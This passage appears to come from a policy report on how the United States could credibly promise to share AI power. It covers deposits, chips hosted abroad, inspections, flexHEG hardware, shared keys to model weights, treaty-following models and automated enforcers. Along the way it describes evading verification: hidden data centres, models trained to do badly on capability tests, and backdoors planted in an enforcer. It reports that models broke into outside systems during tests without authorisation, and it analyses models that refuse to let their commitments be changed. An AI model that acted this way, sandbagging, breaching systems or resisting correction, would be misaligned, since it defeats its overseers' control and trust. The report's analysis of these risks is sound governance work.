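If a promise has no end date, it is not obvious when the deposit should be returned. Patell and Guest suggest holding it until some years after American AI reaches an agreed level. The recipient could use those years to catch up or negotiate a lasting settlement. If it did neither, the United States could recover the deposit and then break the promise.

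The deposit must also be worth more than a party would gain by breaking the agreement, but escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody owns yet, as Forethought observes. In its example of a race for 10,000 units, the United States would gain 5,000 by breaking an even split but holds only 10 today. If it deposited all 10 and then broke the agreement, it would forfeit them and still end up with 9,990.

Increasing the deposit as the economy grows would help, but under an equal split the United States would have to deposit its entire share to offset the 5,000 units it could take from China. If the deal gave China only 2,000 of the 10,000 units, the United States would gain 2,000 by breaking it, so a deposit of slightly more than a quarter of its own 8,000 units would be enough. Escrow can therefore secure a modest transfer much more easily than an equal division of power. Patell and Guest also suggest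 depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects, but losing these would probably not deter a government that wanted to dominate the world.

Finally, a powerful depositor such as the United States might take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it saw the United States attack another country. To recover the deposit, the United States would then have to attack the holder and the other country at the same time. Destroying the deposit works for machines, but dollars would be a poor deposit because the United States can create more of them.

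Even a large sum held abroad may not deter a government. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. But Russia had not agreed to forfeit this money, and its foreign minister later said that nobody had predicted the freeze. A penalty Russia did not expect could not have deterred it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the parties agree on penalties beforehand, which would at least let each party know what it could lose by breaking its promise.

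### Keeping AI chips abroad

Patell and Guest think computing power could work well as a deposit. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them. They might also become more valuable as AI improves, while a fixed sum of money would matter less and less.

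The most important factor is how much the United States could do with the chips it kept at home. Suppose American developers own 10 million advanced chips and need 6 million to keep a decisive lead. If 3 million are abroad and the host destroys them all, the United States still has enough. Their loss would end the lead only if more than 4 million were abroad. Nobody knows how many chips a decisive lead requires, and better algorithms could lower the number within a year.

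The deposit would also lose value if the United States stopped replacing old chips, since newer ones soon do the same work more cheaply. An agreement could require it to keep a fixed share of its total computing power abroad, but other countries would have to know how much it had at home. And if the United States planned to break its promise, it could first copy its best models to domestic data centres and move its most important work there.

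Choosing a host is probably the hardest part. China would have a strong reason to punish the United States for breaking a promise to it, but it might also seize the chips for its own use even if the United States kept its word. A small ally would be less likely to steal the chips, but also less likely to punish the United States on China's behalf, especially if it relied on American protection and earned money from hosting. Spreading the chips across several countries would limit what any one host could steal, but the penalty would then require several governments to act against the United States at once.

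Data centres abroad are also exposed to attack by third countries. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), an investor's newsletter, reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates went down at once, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi. If a third country destroyed the American chips, the United States would lose its deposit without having broken any promise, and the recipient would lose its guarantee until the United States sent new chips.

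## Inspections and technical limits that hold the provider to its promise

A country that hosts American chips as a deposit can punish the United States for breaking its promise only if it finds out. Inspections can reveal a breach, but the United States could still break the promise and accept the penalty. Technical limits built into chips, models or weapons would ideally make breaking it impossible. Inspections are closer to being ready, but they do little for a recipient that cannot impose a penalty, such as Ghana.

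### Checking that access is real

Suppose an American developer promises Brazil access to its best model. Brazil would notice at once if the service stopped, but might not notice a switch to a cheaper model. Test questions sent through the API would not reliably reveal the switch, because a dishonest developer might recognise them and use the better model only for those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness and distinguishes promising a particular model from promising the developer's best model. In both cases Brazil needs proof that the promised model produced the answers, and in the second it also needs proof that the developer has nothing better.

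| Promise | What the recipient must confirm | Can it do so now? |
|---|---|---|
| To deliver chips | That they arrived and work | Yes |
| To give access to a named model | That this model produces the answers | Largely, unless a powerful state is determined to cheat |
| To give access to the best model | The same, and that no better model exists | Not reliably |
| To train nothing above an agreed size | What every large data centre did, and that none is hidden | Not reliably |

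*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can already verify transfers of chips about as well as earlier transfers of sensitive technology. The main obstacle is that the provider must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse the chips. Rules on what data centres compute are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues consider this impossible today but probably achievable after five years of serious effort, which would mean 2030 even if the work had begun in 2025.

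Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, can help prove which model produced an answer. Brazil and the developer would first inspect a small test program together. The developer would then load its encrypted model and Brazil its encrypted questions, and the chip would run the program without showing either side the other's data. A digital signature would confirm that the chip had run the approved program. Brazil would learn whether the model was the promised one without learning anything about its weights. The developer could not train the model to pass the test because it would never have seen the questions.

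The nonprofit OpenMined has demonstrated this kind of exchange with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks companies and regulators could use it at scale now. But confidential computing was designed for commercial customers, and he warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

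To protect state secrets, Harack suggests adding a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Each state's chips would record a digital fingerprint of every computation without revealing its contents. The state would later bring the original data to the neutral centre. If the data matched the fingerprint, inspectors would know that nobody had altered it, and they could run their tests there without taking the data away.

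### Why absence is hardest to prove

To show that it had no better model than the one it shared, the United States would have to account for every large group of AI chips it controlled. Baker and colleagues divide this work into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that data centres' reports of their work are true, that the reported models meet the rules, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that there are no hidden data centres. If the promise covered only one named model, Brazil could skip the search for unreported work.

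A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheater is about 30%. Finding one hidden data centre would prove cheating, but there could still be one elsewhere however many buildings inspectors search and find empty.

Small gaps in inspectors' chip counts also matter. Suppose the United States owned 10 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them. If the missing 100,000 were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days, roughly 17 times the estimated total used to train GPT-4.

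Baker and colleagues therefore want six independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. If a data centre reported a small job but drew enough power for a large one, inspectors would ask why. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

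The human sources need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret. If each person in a secret project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure, while one with 20 has less than a 10% chance. Secret projects may become harder to expose as AI takes over more of the research, with fewer people involved. The technical sources would be less affected, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around most of them until engineers make considerable progress. Their methods are also designed to detect thousands of chips working for months, so a small group of chips running a hidden model could go undetected.

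Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could provide simpler evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Unlike a customer, an evaluator with access to internal models could tell whether a developer was holding back a better one. But the companies can withdraw these pledges, and an evaluator at OpenAI would not see a secret government project elsewhere. Brazil would also need to know who chose the evaluators and whether they could report to a foreign government. The US government might object to foreign evaluators, since its June order on Fable 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

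### A chip that enforces the agreement

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device called a flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor for inspection.

Suppose the United States wants to give Brazil a model that it can't take back, without letting Brazil or a thief copy the weights. The arrangement could work like this:

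1. The developer encrypts the weights so that only certain flexHEG devices in Brazil can unlock them.
2. When a Brazilian ministry sends a request, the guarantee processor checks it against the stored rules, for example that the model's safeguards are in place, and blocks the computation if it breaks them.
3. The AI chip runs the model inside the enclosure. The developer cannot see the request, and the ministry cannot extract the weights or remove the safeguards.
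4. The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work, such as that it trained no model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret keys. The device could also blow tiny fuses that disable the AI chip for good.

This would ease the choice between API access and a copy of the weights. Brazil would have private and lasting use of the model, while the developer would still prevent copying and dangerous uses. No other device in this field comes as close to meeting each side's main concern.

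Whether Brazil's access would last depends on who controls the devices' software. The devices might need an update about every three months, to fix security flaws and change rules, and might stop working without one. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip's owner or a group of states could set the chip's rules. If only the US government could sign updates, it could cut Brazil off by not signing them, much as it can cut off API access.

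*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests requiring several major states or blocs to sign any new rules, while letting fewer signatures extend the old ones. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its own data centres on the old ones. But if three powers share control and an extension needs two signatures, two of them could threaten to shut down the third's chips. The devices could also permanently allow certain uses, such as running a model that the states had approved as safe. That would protect Brazil best, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

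Each side must also trust the device, and a rival might suspect the manufacturer of hiding a back door in it. The designers would therefore publish the plans. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them.

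Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but less than a 10% chance if only 100 were sabotaged. These inspections would help against a state that needed thousands of unrestricted chips to train a model, but much less against a thief, who might need to defeat only one device to extract a model's weights.

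In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues estimated that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take "several years" to develop. They are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions might rely on seals, cameras and simpler rules. States would also have to register or otherwise track powerful chips that lack the device. A state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making new chips without the device, though its partners might foresee this.

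Some rules will remain impossible for any chip to enforce. For example, when a model searches banking software for flaws, the guarantee processor cannot detect whether the user intends to fix them or attack the bank.

### Keeping two powers in balance

FlexHEGs could also address a rival's fear of falling permanently behind. Aarne and Petrie describe several possible rules for the United States and China. The devices could limit how much computation each country uses to train a model, but a country with better methods would still pull ahead. A limit on what models can do would address this directly, but developers could get around it by training a model to do badly on tests.

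Another rule could prevent an American model from running until China had received a copy to use on Chinese devices. This would enforce a promise to share, but the rule is hard to program without a trusted third party to hold the model during the exchange. Alternatively, each country could be allowed to veto the other's largest training runs. China might then approve an American run only in return for access to the finished model.

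The United States would probably prefer to promise only that it would not threaten China's nuclear deterrent, since this would let it keep its lead. China would have reason to ask for more, because by the time an unforeseen technology threatened its deterrent, it might be too far behind to negotiate.

All these rules fail if one country secretly gets around its devices. Suppose the United States found a flaw that let it train models freely. It could then refuse to sign any update that released China from the rules, leaving China restricted and worse off than without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that uses the devices only to verify compliance would probably be more stable than one that uses them to enforce rules. Under a verification-only agreement, China could lift its own restrictions as soon as it caught the United States cheating.

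They also estimate when either country would want to cheat. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The value of cheating is the value of winning multiplied by the cheater's chance of winning and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. They suggest that an agreement could hold if winning is worth 1.5, the cheater has a 75% chance of winning, and a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

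At those values, cheating is worth 1.01, so the agreement narrowly fails, though a risk of 12% would be enough for it to hold. If slow detection gave the cheater a 90% chance of winning, the risk would have to be at least 26% to deter cheating. A device that hides cheating for longer than expected could therefore undo an agreement even between governments that both fear a race.

### Weights that need several keys

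States could share control of a single model without putting a special device on every chip. In MacAskill's proposed consortium, for example, the founding members would divide the encrypted weights among themselves. A standard cryptographic method could split the key among five states so that any three, but no fewer, could unlock the model. The United States could not then run the model alone, and any three states could keep it switched off by withholding their shares of the key.

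This protects only the locked copy. If the American developer had kept another copy from training, it would not need the key. Once three states unlocked the model on ordinary chips, whoever ran those chips could save the weights and use them again without permission. The states would therefore have to both train and run the model on flexHEGs or similar devices, which unlock weights only inside the enclosure.

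The United States could also train a successor alone and let the jointly held model go out of date. Its partners' control would then last only as long as the model was hard to replace, which might be a few months if developers keep releasing models at their present pace. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to cover new training runs, and inspectors would again have to search for secret ones. Any three partners could also abuse joint control by demanding payment to unlock a model that everyone needed.

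### AI that refuses to break the promise

A provider could also build its promise into how a model behaves. Developers write model specifications, which describe how a model should act, and then train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could require models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They compare this to treaty-following AI, which refuses orders that would violate a treaty. For example, if a treaty guaranteed Brazil access to a model, the AI system managing the data centre would refuse an order to cut Brazil off.

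An operator could deceive such a system by telling it that Brazil had agreed, or by splitting the order into steps that each looked harmless. Treaties are also vague. If the United States cut Brazil off for "security reasons", someone would have to decide whether this was a violation, and the developer that trained the system would have a lot of influence over how the system interpreted the treaty.

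Training a model to follow the treaty would not yet make the provider's promise believable, because current training isn't reliable enough. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, without the developers' authorisation. Those developers wanted their models to stay within the limits, whereas the operator of a treaty-following model might later want to remove its limits, and could retrain the model if it had the weights.

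Patell and Guest think a rule on sovereignty could still send a useful signal. The government could publish the procedure for changing a specification, restrict access to models without the rule, and audit any use of those models. These steps would not stop a determined president, but breaking the promise would involve more people, and other countries might get some warning.

A more ambitious design would make each model refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same commitment. Engineers could try to build the successor without the model's help, but this might become impractical as AI does more of the research. The design would be dangerous if it worked, because developers must be able to correct a model that has learned the wrong goals. A model that protected its commitments from change could make a mistake permanent, or preserve a rule that someone had inserted for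 their own benefit.

### Weapons that can only defend

Since even a harmless model can contribute to weapons, Patell and Guest also consider limiting the weapons directly. An "active shield" would have controls that prevent its use in a first strike, for example by letting it fire only after it detected an attack. The electronic locks already on nuclear weapons stop an officer from launching without permission but do not restrict the government.

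China would need to know that the controls were real, that the United States could not remove them, and that the United States was not building replacement weapons without them. It would have little reason to feel safer unless weapons with these controls made up a large part of the American arsenal. The United States might also deceive the sensors with a fake incoming attack to unlock its weapons, while China might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler control could disable a missile as soon as it left American territory. This control would need only the missile's location, though false navigation signals might still make that location wrong.

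Missile shields would be dangerous even with perfect controls, because an interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles can still protect its owner from retaliation after a first strike with other weapons.

Inspection is especially difficult for weapons because states do not want rivals to study them. Harack and colleagues think compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons can barely be verified today, and they expect only limited improvement after five years of work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a flexHEG inside a drone could show that its software had been trained to refuse offensive missions. They call this one of their most speculative ideas, and it is unclear how to stop a military from replacing the chip when a war begins.

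### A jointly built enforcer

Two rivals that don't trust each other to punish violations could automate the punishment. Patell and Guest describe an automatic switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The penalty would not depend on another government's willingness to act. But an enemy could trigger the switch by faking evidence of a strike, and an accident could also trigger it. If the detector had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 31%.

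A more capable AI enforcer could weigh conflicting evidence before it acted. In a sharing agreement between the United States and China, it might hold the keys to a jointly owned model, check each month whether each country had met its obligations, and withhold access from one that had not. Both countries would have to agree on how to train the enforcer and supervise every stage of the training. Otherwise, one of them could insert a hidden instruction that made the enforcer favor it at a critical moment, and no existing test can reliably rule this out. They would also have to update the enforcer together as AI advanced, and a country that benefited from its weaknesses could block the update.

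The enforcer would also need enough power to enforce its decisions. If it ran in an American data centre, the United States could switch it off. A site in a neutral country would be safer in peacetime, but would not protect it from a much stronger military. Giving the enforcer weapons to defend itself would be more dangerous, because anyone who captured or retrained it could gain the decisive advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. An enforcer that only held keys would be far less dangerous, but the United States could ignore it once it had trained a better model of its own.
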